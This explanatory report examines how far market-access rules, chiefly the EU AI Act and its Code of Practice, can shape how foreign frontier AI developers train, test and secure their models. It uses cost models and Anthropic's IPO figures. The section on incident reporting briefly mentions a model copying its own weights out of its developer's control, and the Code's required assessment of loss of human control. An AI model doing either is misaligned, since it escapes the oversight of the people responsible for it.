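# Market-access leverage over foreign frontier AI developers and its limits

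## What market-access leverage is and when it is expected to work

Market-access leverage is a government's power to change a foreign firm's conduct by setting conditions for selling to its residents. A toy maker that sells in Europe, for example, has to leave out the chemicals that European law bans, wherever its factory is. This power matters in artificial intelligence because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so nearly every other government has few of them to regulate at home but does have customers to offer. Market-access leverage may change how a company builds a frontier model, meaning an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, or only what the company sells in that government's market.

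Market access is one of several ways a government can influence a foreign AI developer. The developer's home government can also inspect its offices, question its staff and regulate work that never leads to a sale. A government whose only hold over the company is access to customers can fine it or shut it out of the market, and even a fine is hard to collect from a firm with no staff or assets in the country. With export controls, a government withholds something the foreign firm wants to buy, such as advanced chips. Persuasion through diplomacy, treaties or voluntary pledges depends on the other side's consent. In *Exporting Standards* (2014), the legal scholar Anu Bradford places market access somewhere between consent and coercion, because firms would often prefer a different rule but adjust when staying away would cost them more.

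Rules can apply at several points in a model's life. A developer begins with pre-training, in which thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's parameters, or weights, until it predicts text and other data well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse certain requests. During this process, the developer tests the model's capabilities, including dangerous ones such as helping with a cyberattack, and protects the weights against theft. Employees often use the model inside the company before it is released, or even if it never is, which is called internal use. The developer can release the model in two main ways. It may keep the model on its own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, in which case it can later withdraw a feature or stop serving a country. Or it may publish the model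 as open weights, which anyone can download and run, and then it cannot take the model back. A condition on sales applies most naturally to release. To affect the earlier stages, a government has to make release depend on what the developer did months before.

### Bradford's five conditions

The strongest form of market-access leverage is the Brussels Effect, named by Bradford (2012). The EU sets a rule for its own market, foreign companies follow it there, and some of them then find it simpler to follow it everywhere. In Bradford's theory, this happens only when five conditions all hold.

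The first condition for leverage is the size of the market relative to a firm's sales elsewhere. An EU directive on scrapped cars, which covers recyclable parts and toxic metals, had little effect on American carmakers because they sold almost no cars in the EU. It did affect Korean and Japanese carmakers, who had many European buyers. Leverage therefore differs between industries and can differ between firms in the same industry.

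A big market is of little use to a government that lacks regulatory capacity, meaning officials who understand the industry and the legal authority to punish firms, up to excluding them. The government also needs the political will to write strict rules, because only the strictest rule spreads, since a firm that meets it will usually satisfy the laxer ones too. Bradford recounts that the United States led in consumer and environmental protection until the 1980s and European firms adapted, and that the roles have since reversed. When two governments are strict about different things, a firm that cannot separate its markets may end up meeting a combination of rules tougher than either government asked for.

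The fourth condition is that the people or things being regulated cannot easily move. Consumers stay where they live, so a firm that wants to sell to them has to meet the local rules. Capital is more mobile, and a heavy European tax on financial trading could send the trades elsewhere. AI developers can choose where to put their data centres, so they could avoid a rule that covered only training done in Europe by training elsewhere. A rule that covers every model on sale to Europeans, wherever it was trained, is much harder to avoid.

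Those four conditions can secure compliance inside the regulated market. Any change outside it depends on the fifth condition, that the product is costly to split into a compliant version for the regulated market and a different one for elsewhere. In an interview in *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said that this condition "does the most analytical work in the theory", because it explains why the same company follows one rule globally and another only locally.

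Some business activities cannot be split between markets for legal reasons. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal could not go ahead anywhere, although the American authorities had already cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Splitting can also be too expensive. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemicals law because separate product lines for separate markets cost too much. In other cases the obstacle is technical. Bradford wrote in 2014 that Google had to adjust its global operations to European privacy standards because it could not easily isolate its European data. Some firms could split a product but prefer to keep one brand with one reputation.

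Companies can vary many products and practices by market. Film distributors gave DVDs regional codes so that they could vary content and price, and employers keep different working hours in different countries without much trouble. Crops are harder to separate. American farmers could grow one harvest for Europe and another, with more genetically modified varieties, for other markets, but they would need separate fields, equipment and storage, so some planted only what the EU had approved.

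Bradford also warned that if only a technical obstacle stops companies from making different versions of a product for different markets, they have a reason to remove it. This warning matters a good deal for software.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, treated the fifth condition as a comparison of costs and applied it to the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. They argued that much depends on how early in development the compliant version has to diverge from the version offered elsewhere. "Early forking" means splitting a product at a basic stage, such as training, so that the company must build and maintain two versions. A notice telling users that they are talking to a machine is easy to add for one country and leave out for the rest. But if a rule forced a developer to change its pre-training,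 the company would have to pay for a second large training run or give everyone the compliant model. Siegmann and Anderljung thought worldwide compliance likely for some general-purpose models, but said this depended on whether the final law covered such models and whether compliance required early forking.

The rules most likely to spread are those that reach deep into development. They are also the most expensive to obey, so they give a developer the most reason to stay out of the market.

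### De facto and de jure effects

Bradford uses the term "de facto Brussels Effect" for cases where a firm also sells the EU-compliant version of its product outside the EU. The de jure Brussels Effect is the adoption by other governments of rules modelled on the EU's. In Bradford's original account, the de facto effect leads to the de jure one, because exporters that already bear the cost of meeting the European standard lobby their home governments to impose it on their domestic competitors too. There is little evidence for that sequence. Siegmann and Anderljung looked for cases and found one clear example, a European scheme for corporate environmental management that became the basis of an international standard. Governments also copy EU law because it is a ready-made text from an experienced regulator, because the EU promotes it in international bodies, or because it makes trade with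 the EU easier.

The privacy scholar Graham Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, complains that people use "the Brussels effect" loosely for four separate things: EU laws that apply directly to firms abroad, copying by foreign legislatures, voluntary adoption by companies, and the spread of EU standards through international agreements. The complaint is fair. A long list of countries with European-style laws is direct evidence only of what legislatures did, but it is often offered as proof of European power over technology companies. Copying matters indirectly, since each new country with the same rule shrinks the market in which a firm could still sell the non-compliant version.

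### The data protection precedent

The standard example of successful market-access leverage is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. It applies to foreign companies that serve people in the EU and gives those people rights such as having their data erased or moved to another service. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, calls it the most celebrated digital example of the Brussels Effect.

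There is good evidence for the de jure effect, in which other countries adopt laws like the EU's. Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* reports that total as of March 2025, though the count starts with Sweden in 1973 and includes laws that owe little to the EU. A country-by-country tracker from CEPA, a think tank, is a closer guide because it follows the spread of the GDPR in particular. It lists Sri Lanka's law as directly modelled on the GDPR and Kenya's as explicitly following it. Enforcement lags behind legislation. Egypt passed its law in 2020 but had no regulator to apply it, and Indonesia still lacked a supervisory body in mid-2025.

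GDPR-style laws spread partly because the EU lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose protection it judges adequate, so a government that copies the GDPR may make trade easier for its firms. Siegmann and Anderljung found no equivalent clause in the draft AI Act. Crum gives another reason to doubt that AI regulation will spread the same way: privacy law dealt with fairly well-defined harms and had decades of precedent behind it, while AI regulators face risks that nobody can yet define well.

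The usual evidence for the de facto Brussels Effect is that Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies for the GDPR in spring 2018 and applied the new versions to users everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung judged the effect strong, partly because an undergraduate thesis found that 58% of popular websites offered Americans the rights to erase and to move their data.

The most systematic test suggests the opposite. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019 and measured how the wording changed. ("California effect" is an older name for the same idea, from the belief that California's strict emission rules changed cars across the United States.) Between April and July 2018, the average policy shown to American users grew by about 17%, compared with 60% for the European sites. Of the 357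 sites in the American group, 133, including Amazon, added no new text, and fewer than a fifth changed as much as Google and Facebook did.

These averages might only reflect differences between kinds of website, so Frankenreiter also compared 67 services that had both an American and a European policy. In 33 of them, the company had added noticeably more new text to the European policy. Coders then checked the policies of 246 sites against nine GDPR requirements. Most of the American services that had revised their policies reserved at least some of the new protections for Europeans. In ProMarket, Frankenreiter called the worldwide changes at Google and Facebook "outliers, not the norm".

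It can take a company little effort to offer different terms in different jurisdictions. In April 2018, Airbnb's American privacy policy told all users they could ask the company to erase their personal information. By January 2019, it said users could do so "in certain jurisdictions".

The two sets of results are partly compatible, because a website can offer Americans erasure and portability and still keep the rest of the GDPR for Europeans. Privacy policies are also only promises, and outsiders cannot easily check what a company does with the data. Still, the study seriously weakens the idea that online services find it too expensive to treat Europeans differently. Even among firms that did extend GDPR protections worldwide, Frankenreiter found little sign that the cost of treating Europeans differently drove the decision, and thought publicity and brand were more plausible motives. If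 that is right, the best-known case of the Brussels Effect rests partly on choices that companies did not have to make and could later reverse.

### What a rule can change

"Compliance" covers everything from a new web page to a different model, so it helps to sort the possible results of an access rule by what the developer actually alters. There are five:

1. Availability in one market. The developer withdraws a product, delays it, or geoblocks it, which means refusing service to users who appear to be in a given territory.
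2. Documents and disclosures. The developer publishes or files something it would otherwise have kept to itself or never written, such as a privacy notice or a report on its safety tests.
3. Features of the local product. Users in one country get an age check, a content filter or a deletion button that others do not.
4. The product worldwide. The developer gives all its customers the compliant version, as Google and Facebook did with their privacy policies.
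5. How the developer trains, tests and secures the model. It might leave certain data out of pre-training, run a test for dangerous capabilities that it would have skipped, or protect the weights better against thieves.

Only the last two count as shaping how companies build models abroad. A change in availability, paperwork or local features can still bring real benefits, such as letting a European get personal data deleted. But the company continues to train the same model, use it internally and sell it to everyone else. A local change is enough for some harms but gives little protection against others. A criminal outside Europe can use the unrestricted model against a European hospital, and a thief who copies the weights can use features that the company had switched off in Italy.

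These levels can be hard to tell apart. A duty to report on safety tests concerns documents, but a company that has no tests to report may have to start running them, and the rule then affects development. If a developer trained a separate model for one country at great expense and left its main model unchanged, the result would still be a local product. A worldwide change can also be technically minor, since labeling every AI-generated image need not involve any change to training.

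Timing alone is weak evidence that a rule changed a developer's behavior. A developer may adopt a practice just as a rule arrives but have planned it for years, or want it for its reputation, as Frankenreiter suspects of the companies that extended the GDPR's protections to Americans. Attributing the change to the rule requires some reason to think the developer would have acted differently without it.

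## How a developer decides whether to comply, split its product or leave

One way to judge whether a rule changed a developer's conduct is to work out what each response would have cost the company. Siegmann and Anderljung treat the response as two decisions. The company first decides whether the EU market is still worth serving under the new rule. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the EU-compliant version everywhere or split the product. The de facto Brussels Effect happens only when a company stays and sells the compliant version everywhere.

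### Staying or leaving

A company that cares only about profit stays in the EU if its sales there earn more than the rule costs it. The costs include compliance (meeting the requirements) and verification (proving that the company has met them). Either can be fixed, meaning the company pays it once however many customers it has, or variable, meaning it grows with sales. Writing a risk-management procedure is mostly a fixed cost, while hiring people to check a system's decisions is mostly a variable one. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of Facebook, which had somewhere between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators in 2021 and would need more as its user base grew.

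The company also has to count the expected fine, which is the possible fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. Even a company that tries to comply could be fined, because the regulator may read the rule differently.

A rule can also shrink the market if it makes the product more expensive or worse and Europeans buy less of it. Siegmann and Anderljung expected ordinary consumers to cut back little, but a manufacturer that dislikes the rules on AI in machinery can build its next factory outside Europe.

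A hypothetical developer has worldwide revenue of $10 billion a year, 20% of it from the EU, and keeps half of its revenue after paying the costs of serving customers. Its EU business therefore brings in $2 billion and earns $1 billion before the costs of the rule. The rule costs the company $50 million in fixed compliance, $20 million in variable compliance for EU customers and $30 million in expected fines. That leaves $900 million, so the company is far better off staying.

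The invented market share and profit margin are plausible. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% to 22%, depending on whether they used GDP, AI spending or software sales. They also cited venture capitalists who put the average AI company's profit margin at 50% to 60%.

### One version or two

A company that stays has to pay the fixed cost of a compliant version in any case. It still has to choose what to sell everyone else. Siegmann and Anderljung compare its profit outside the EU under the two options, and one version wins when

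R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F₂ − D

The number 1 marks the outcome if the company sells the compliant version outside the EU, and 2 marks the outcome if it sells a different version there.

- R is revenue outside the EU. R₁ is lower than R₂ if customers there find the compliant version slower, dearer or less capable. It is higher if they take EU compliance as a sign of quality.
- V is the variable cost of compliance outside the EU. V₁ includes extending EU-standard monitoring and oversight to all those customers, while V₂ covers only what other governments require.
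- F₂ is the fixed cost of bringing a separate version into line with other countries' rules. There is no F₁, because Siegmann and Anderljung assume for simplicity that a product which satisfies the EU satisfies everyone else.
- D is the cost of duplication, which means building, testing and maintaining a second version. The cost of working out which customer should get which version can go here too.

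If other countries' rules are light, V₂ and F₂ are close to zero and the condition becomes simpler:

lost profit outside the EU + variable compliance cost outside the EU < cost of duplication

The first term is lost profit rather than lost revenue because a company that loses a customer also saves the cost of serving that customer.

The hypothetical developer sells $8 billion a year outside the EU. If a second version would cost it $200 million a year and extending EU compliance to its other customers would cost $80 million, the choice between them depends on how much those customers dislike the compliant version.

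| | Compliance cuts non-EU revenue by 1% | Compliance cuts non-EU revenue by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | $80m | $400m |
| Lost profit, at a 50% margin | $40m | $200m |
| Variable compliance cost outside the EU | $80m | $80m |
| Total cost of one version | $120m | $280m |
| Cost of keeping two versions | $200m | $200m |
| Cheaper choice | One version | Two versions |

The two options cost the same when compliance loses the company 3% of its non-EU revenue. That threshold is low, and it falls as the company's sales outside the EU grow. If non-EU sales doubled to $16 billion and the variable cost doubled with them, while a second version still cost $200 million, the company would split its product if compliance lost it more than 0.5% of non-EU revenue. The relative size of the EU market therefore matters in the second step, while the first step depends on how much money the company makes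 there.

### How the type of duty changes the answer

Early forking favours one version because it makes duplication expensive. A company that wants two versions needs a second training run, a second round of safety tests and staff to keep both models up to date. It also loses some economies of scale, since improvements to one model may not carry over to the other. These costs have grown since 2022, when Siegmann and Anderljung cited an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*), though not all of that went on training. If early forking raised the invented developer's duplication cost from $200 million to $1 billion, it would keep one version unless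 compliance cost it more than 23% of its non-EU revenue.

A change made late in development has the opposite effect. When European driver-assistance rules changed in 2018, Tesla cut back Autopilot in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. An AI developer can similarly add a filter that blocks certain answers for European users, or give a shared model a short round of extra training for Europe. Suppose maintaining such a filter as a separate European feature cost $5 million a year, while extending it to everyone cost nothing. The company would still limit the filter to Europe if using it elsewhere lost more than about 0.1% of non-EU revenue.

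Splitting also requires the company to tell its customers apart by location. It can check users' IP addresses or rely on regional app stores, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected this to be cheap unless regulators punished honest mistakes. The same checks let a company geoblock a feature in Europe, in which case it has no compliant version to offer elsewhere.

It is less clear whether developers will extend paperwork requirements beyond Europe. A developer can send a report to a European regulator without changing its model, so a separate policy for Europe costs almost nothing, and even a small drawback to disclosing the same information elsewhere is enough to favour having one. Yet Siegmann and Anderljung expected technical documentation to spread beyond the EU, because once a company has written it, some customers elsewhere will want it and few will object. Much depends on whether disclosure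 harms the company. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that if Google had to publish its whole search model, which would let website owners manipulate their rankings, it might run separate algorithms for Europe and the rest of the world.

A company does not always keep a single version when separate versions would have to diverge early in development. The draft AI Act asked for training data suited to the place where a high-risk system would operate. Siegmann and Anderljung warned that a strict reading, under which systems for Europe could be trained only on European data, would push companies to build separate models. Once a company has paid for a separate European model, avoiding the cost of duplication is no longer a reason to sell that model elsewhere.

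### When a threat to leave is credible

A company's threat to leave a market is credible when leaving would be better for it than staying on the terms offered. The cost of staying includes the cost of either selling the compliant version everywhere or maintaining separate versions, because a company that leaves can sell its non-compliant version to everyone else without paying for duplication. Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge that firms actually decide whether to stay and whether to split their product at the same time.

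Complying inside the EU costs the hypothetical developer $100 million. If compliance would lose it 1% of its non-EU revenue, it sells one version worldwide, which costs another $120 million, and staying in the EU is still worth $780 million. If compliance would lose it 5%, it spends $200 million on two versions instead, and staying is worth $700 million. In both cases its threat to leave is a bluff, because it would be better off leaving only if the total cost passed $1 billion.

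Companies more often decide whether to withhold a single product than whether to leave a whole market. Suppose a new feature would earn the developer $40 million a year in the EU and cost $100 million to make compliant. The developer could credibly threaten to withhold that feature, but not to close its entire European business.

The same arithmetic gives a different result for a free open-weight model. Suppose the developer earns only $10 million a year from the model in the EU, perhaps by selling technical support. A 50% margin, as before, leaves $5 million. If compliance and expected fines still cost $100 million, offering the model in the EU loses $95 million a year. With no variable costs and no risk of a fine, it would still lose $45 million.

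The company might offer the model anyway if it saw enough value beyond direct sales, such as outside programmers improving the model or building products around it. Otherwise its threat to keep the model out of Europe is credible. The company may also have a large European advertising or cloud business that it would never give up, but this gives a government leverage over the model only if the government can put that business at risk too.

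### Fines on worldwide turnover

A fine based on worldwide turnover can do that because it counts revenue unrelated to the model or to Europe. The AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which is $300 million for the developer in the example. The $30 million in expected fines is therefore equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine.

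Basing the maximum fine on worldwide revenue makes breaking the rule more expensive. In the 1% case, a developer that stayed in the EU and ignored the rule would save $190 million: $50 million in fixed compliance, $20 million in variable compliance in the EU and $120 million for a single worldwide version. If the maximum fine were 3% of EU revenue, or $60 million, the developer would come out ahead even if it were certain to be fined. With the worldwide maximum of $300 million, ignoring the rule stops being profitable once it raises the chance of the maximum fine by about 63 percentage points.

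Few regulators are likely to catch and fully punish offenders that often. The power to bar the model from the market deters this developer more than the fine does, because it puts $1 billion of yearly earnings at risk.

Leaving also becomes more attractive, especially for a company that earns little in the EU. The maximum fine equals 15% of EU revenue for a company that makes a fifth of its sales there, but 150% for one that makes 2%. In the open-weight example, the expected fine of $30 million is six times what the model earns in the EU. If the developer also had $100 billion of revenue from other businesses, the maximum fine would be $3 billion and a one-in-ten chance of paying it would bring the expected fine to $300 million, while the model would still earn $5 million in the EU.

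A company can reduce this risk by complying, but it can remove it only by leaving the market. Vague rules make withdrawal more likely because the company's lawyers cannot tell how much risk would remain if it complied. Siegmann and Anderljung make the related argument that competent enforcement lowers the cost of regulation by making it more predictable.

### What Anthropic's accounts add

Anthropic's IPO filing allows a rough check on the invented numbers. About a third of the company's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (*Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场*, 2026). Total revenue that year was $4.585 billion (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026), so foreign sales were roughly $1.5 billion.

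The EU's share must be less than a third, because foreign sales also include Britain, Japan, India and other countries. The EU would have to account for three-fifths of foreign sales to reach the 20% in the example.

Growth has made compliance easier to afford. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion. If a third still came from abroad, foreign revenue was about $5.4 billion. A fixed compliance cost of $50 million would have been about 3% of foreign revenue in 2025, but less than 1% of foreign revenue in the first half of 2026.

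A company's overall profit is a poor guide to whether it would leave a market, because leaving saves only the costs of serving that market. The company must still pay to train models for its other customers. Although Anthropic made an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, its revenue would fall by much more than its costs if it lost its European customers and could not replace them. Its savings would be especially small because it has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and, as Almazora reports, must pay about 80% of that however much computing power it uses.

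The invented developer might well be able to replace its lost European sales. Anthropic told prospective investors that future demand for advanced AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute". A developer with more demand than its chips can serve can leave Europe and sell the freed capacity elsewhere. If the invented developer recovered 80% of its European earnings this way, leaving would cost it $200 million a year instead of $1 billion. That is less than the $220 million cost of staying in the 1% case, so its threat to leave would become credible. A chip shortage may therefore weaken market-access leverage even over a company with large European sales.

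Selling through intermediaries also complicates an exit. Distribution partners such as Amazon and Google brought in about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales, according to 东方财富网. If Anthropic withdrew from Europe, partners with European customers would lose a product too.

### What the calculation leaves out

The two-step choice covers one company at a time, but what a company loses depends on what its rivals do. If it leaves Europe and they stay, they gain its customers and the revenue to improve their models. The company would have to win those customers back if it returned, so leaving can cost it much more than a year's earnings.

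Rivals affect the second step too. If every large developer sells the compliant version worldwide, customers who dislike it have few alternatives, and each company might lose only 1% of its non-EU revenue. If the others split their products, a company that does not split might lose 5%. With the invented numbers, each company's best choice is to do what the rest are doing. For this reason, Siegmann and Anderljung thought an industry with a few dominant firms could settle on one version more easily. Their example is the EU's voluntary code against online hate speech, which Google, Facebook and other big platforms applied worldwide.

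The calculation includes reputation only through its effect on sales, which can work in the EU's favour. If buyers elsewhere trusted the compliant version more and non-EU revenue rose by 1%, offering one version worldwide would cost the invented developer a net $40 million instead of $120 million. Critics may also attack a company for giving some customers a lower standard than others, as they attacked Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries. Siegmann and Anderljung add that employees of big technology companies have campaigned against their employers' decisions. Sales figures for the year would not show the harm from losing such employees or failing to recruit new ones.

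Some developers also have aims besides profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can appoint most of its directors, and a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders could not easily force such a company to choose the most profitable response. Its leaders' beliefs might lead it to adopt an expensive safety measure worldwide or refuse a profitable change.

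Governments and companies also bargain over many rules at once. The invented developer would pay $100 million a year to obey one EU rule, but ten such rules would cost it everything it earns there. It may therefore fight a cheap rule to discourage the next one, or obey a rule that loses it money in the hope of gentler treatment over privacy or a merger. Because the two sides will meet again, a company can have good reason to carry out a threat that would not be credible if only a single year counted. Withdrawing a product at a loss may persuade this government and others to take its next threat seriously.

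## What the EU requires of model developers based abroad

The EU's AI Act gives a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou the same duties as one in Paris. They apply to general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. Every developer must respect copyright and describe the model's training data, and most must also document the model in detail. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report incidents and protect the weights.

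### How a foreign developer comes under the Act

The Act regulates the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. "Placing on the market" means first making a model available in the EU in the course of business, whether for money or free. *Article 2* covers providers who do this wherever they are based (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu, which belongs to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk).

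The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list the usual ways of placing a model on the EU market, including through a mobile app, a website chatbot, a cloud service, a programming interface or a downloadable file. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules and will base its decisions on the guidelines.

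The Act can apply to a developer that sells nothing in Europe. If a Californian developer licenses its model only to an American software firm, and that firm builds the model into a product it sells in Germany, the Commission treats the model as being on the EU market and the Californian developer as its provider. If the developer has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU, the software firm becomes the provider instead.

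A European company that adapts a foreign model rarely takes over the developer's duties. As a rule of thumb, the Commission says this happens only if adapting the model takes more than a third as much computing as the original training. It expects few companies to reach that threshold for now.

### The 10²⁵ threshold

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a text prompt. A narrow model, such as one that only transcribes speech, does not count even if its training exceeded that threshold.

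The extra duties start at a threshold 100 times higher. Under *Article 51* of the Act, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models. The Act calls this a model with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread through the many products built on the model. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would cross the threshold in about 29 days.

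The count includes fine-tuning and the computing used to generate private synthetic training data, even data the developer throws away. It excludes safety tests and failed experiments. It also excludes the training of a larger "parent" model used to teach a smaller one, so a capable smaller model could stay under the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk, and it can change the threshold as technology improves.

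*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips for large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total number of operations before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, the two weeks start then. The notice gives the number of operations, which may be off by up to 30%, and explains how the developer calculated it.

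A foreign company may therefore have to notify the European Commission about a model months before it has a product to sell. This is only a change to documents on the scale of five possible results of an access rule, because the notice does not alter the training run.

The developer can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission will consider evidence that the model is less capable than expected from its training, but it will not accept planned safeguards as a reason to drop the classification. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

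### Documentation, copyright and a representative in the EU

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* sets the basic duties. The developer must document how it trained and tested the model, including the test results, and give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also publish a summary of the training data, using the AI Office's template. These duties change what the developer documents and discloses, and a company could meet them without changing the model.

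EU law lets copyright holders reserve their works, which bars others from copying them for data mining without permission. Every developer must have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations, and following it means leaving the reserved works out of its training data. Doing this only for Europe would require training a second model (early forking), so developers are more likely to train one version for use worldwide.

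Under the Act's recitals, the copyright duty applies wherever the training takes place, so it covers how a foreign developer trains its models. The recitals explain the Act's purpose but do not bind in the same way as its articles. The duty's practical effect depends on how many reserved works the developer would otherwise have used, which outsiders may struggle to work out from a summary.

A developer based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. Under Article 54, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the developer has met its duties, keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

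Appointing a representative gives the Commission someone in Europe to contact, and perhaps an early warning, but no assets from which to collect a fine. It changes the developer's paperwork and legal arrangements but leaves the model unchanged.

### Testing, risk reduction, incidents and security

Article 55 of the EU AI Act (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets extra duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. For a company that would not otherwise run such tests, this duty counts as a change in how it trains, tests or secures its models.

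The duty to reduce risk is less clear. Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level" but does not prescribe a method. If the danger is that people in Europe will misuse the model, a filter for European users might be enough, which would change only the local product. But the filter would not stop misuse from abroad that harms Europeans.

The Commission could argue that a developer must also address dangers from the use of its model outside the EU, because Article 55 covers risks from a model's development and use as well as from its release in the EU. The developer would then have to apply safeguards worldwide or change how it trains the model. An American developer could reply that the EU has no right to regulate how Americans use an American product. The wording of Article 55 favours the Commission's reading, since it does not limit "use" to use in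 Europe, but a court could disagree.

The security duty is much harder to limit to Europe. Developers have to protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, which for an American company may be mostly in the United States. A thief can steal the weights from any data centre that holds a copy, so a developer that sells the same model everywhere has to secure every copy, not only those that serve European customers. Of all the Act's duties, this one is the most likely to change what a foreign company does outside the EU, unless the company would have taken the same precautions anyway.

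Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents, including theft of a model's weights and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's control. Reporting requires a change to documents, although a company may also need better monitoring to detect incidents.

The Commission considers that the duties to assess and reduce risk begin with the large pre-training run and last as long as the model is in use. A developer could argue that the duties do not apply before release, because the Act exempts research and development up to that point.

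### What the open-source exemption removes

The Act exempts open-source models from some of the basic duties. The developer does not have to write the technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model or appoint a representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. These exemptions do not apply to a model with systemic risk.

To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission rejects licences that forbid commercial use or require large companies to get separate permission. It also rejects models that people can reach only through a paid or advertising-funded website. Developers may still sell optional support.

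A Chinese developer could therefore train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations and publish it under a permissive licence, and the EU would require only the copyright policy and the summary. The AI Office would have no representative of the developer to contact in Europe, even if thousands of European companies used the model. If the developer trained its next model with three times as much computing, the presumption of systemic risk would apply and the developer would have to meet every duty.

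### The Code of Practice

The Act states its duties briefly, and a developer could reasonably wonder what counts as an adequate test or adequate security. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that sets out one accepted way to comply. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies and others. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes its three chapters:

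- Transparency, which includes a standard form for documenting a model.
- Copyright, which covers the policy that Article 53 requires.
- Safety and Security, which applies only to models with systemic risk and covers the duties in Article 55.

Under the Safety and Security chapter, a company writes a framework explaining how it will assess and manage risk. It has to examine four dangers in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company sets in advance the level of each risk it would accept and commits to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks stay within those limits.

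The company then tests the model and, with some exceptions, has independent evaluators test it too. It chooses safeguards to suit the risks, such as filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests or releasing it to a few users first. Its security must be able to stop insiders and outside attackers other than governments. It must report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

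Signatories send the AI Office their framework and a report on each model, as the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain. In each report, the company describes the test results and safeguards and explains why it considers the model safe enough to release.

These commitments could change how a company develops a model, or even stop its release. But the company sets its own limits on acceptable risk, though it has to justify them to the AI Office. A developer with a high tolerance for risk could follow every step of the process and still release a model that a more cautious company would hold back.

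Most of the large American developers have signed the Code. The European Commission says it will focus enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and in the early period will treat those that have not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith. It may also reduce a company's fine because of what the company did under the Code.

Signing the Code does not prove that a company has complied with the Act. Only a formal European technical standard can create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Code is meant to serve until such standards exist. A company that leaves out one chapter must show by other means that it meets that chapter's duties. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

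A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties, so the choice mostly affects how it demonstrates compliance. A non-signatory has to explain to the AI Office how it meets those duties, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code, and it can expect more questions and more requests for access to its models.

### What the Commission can do to a developer

The Commission prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these "technical compliance dialogues" and says the Commission may use its formal powers if they are not enough.

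The mildest formal step is a request for documents or information, which the AI Office first made in August 2026. A company that refuses or sends incomplete or misleading answers can be fined for that alone.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or have independent experts do so. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how companies must give access and how the Commission picks the experts. The law firm CMS says that under an earlier draft, access could extend well beyond what a customer can see, to source code, model weights and the servers that host the model.

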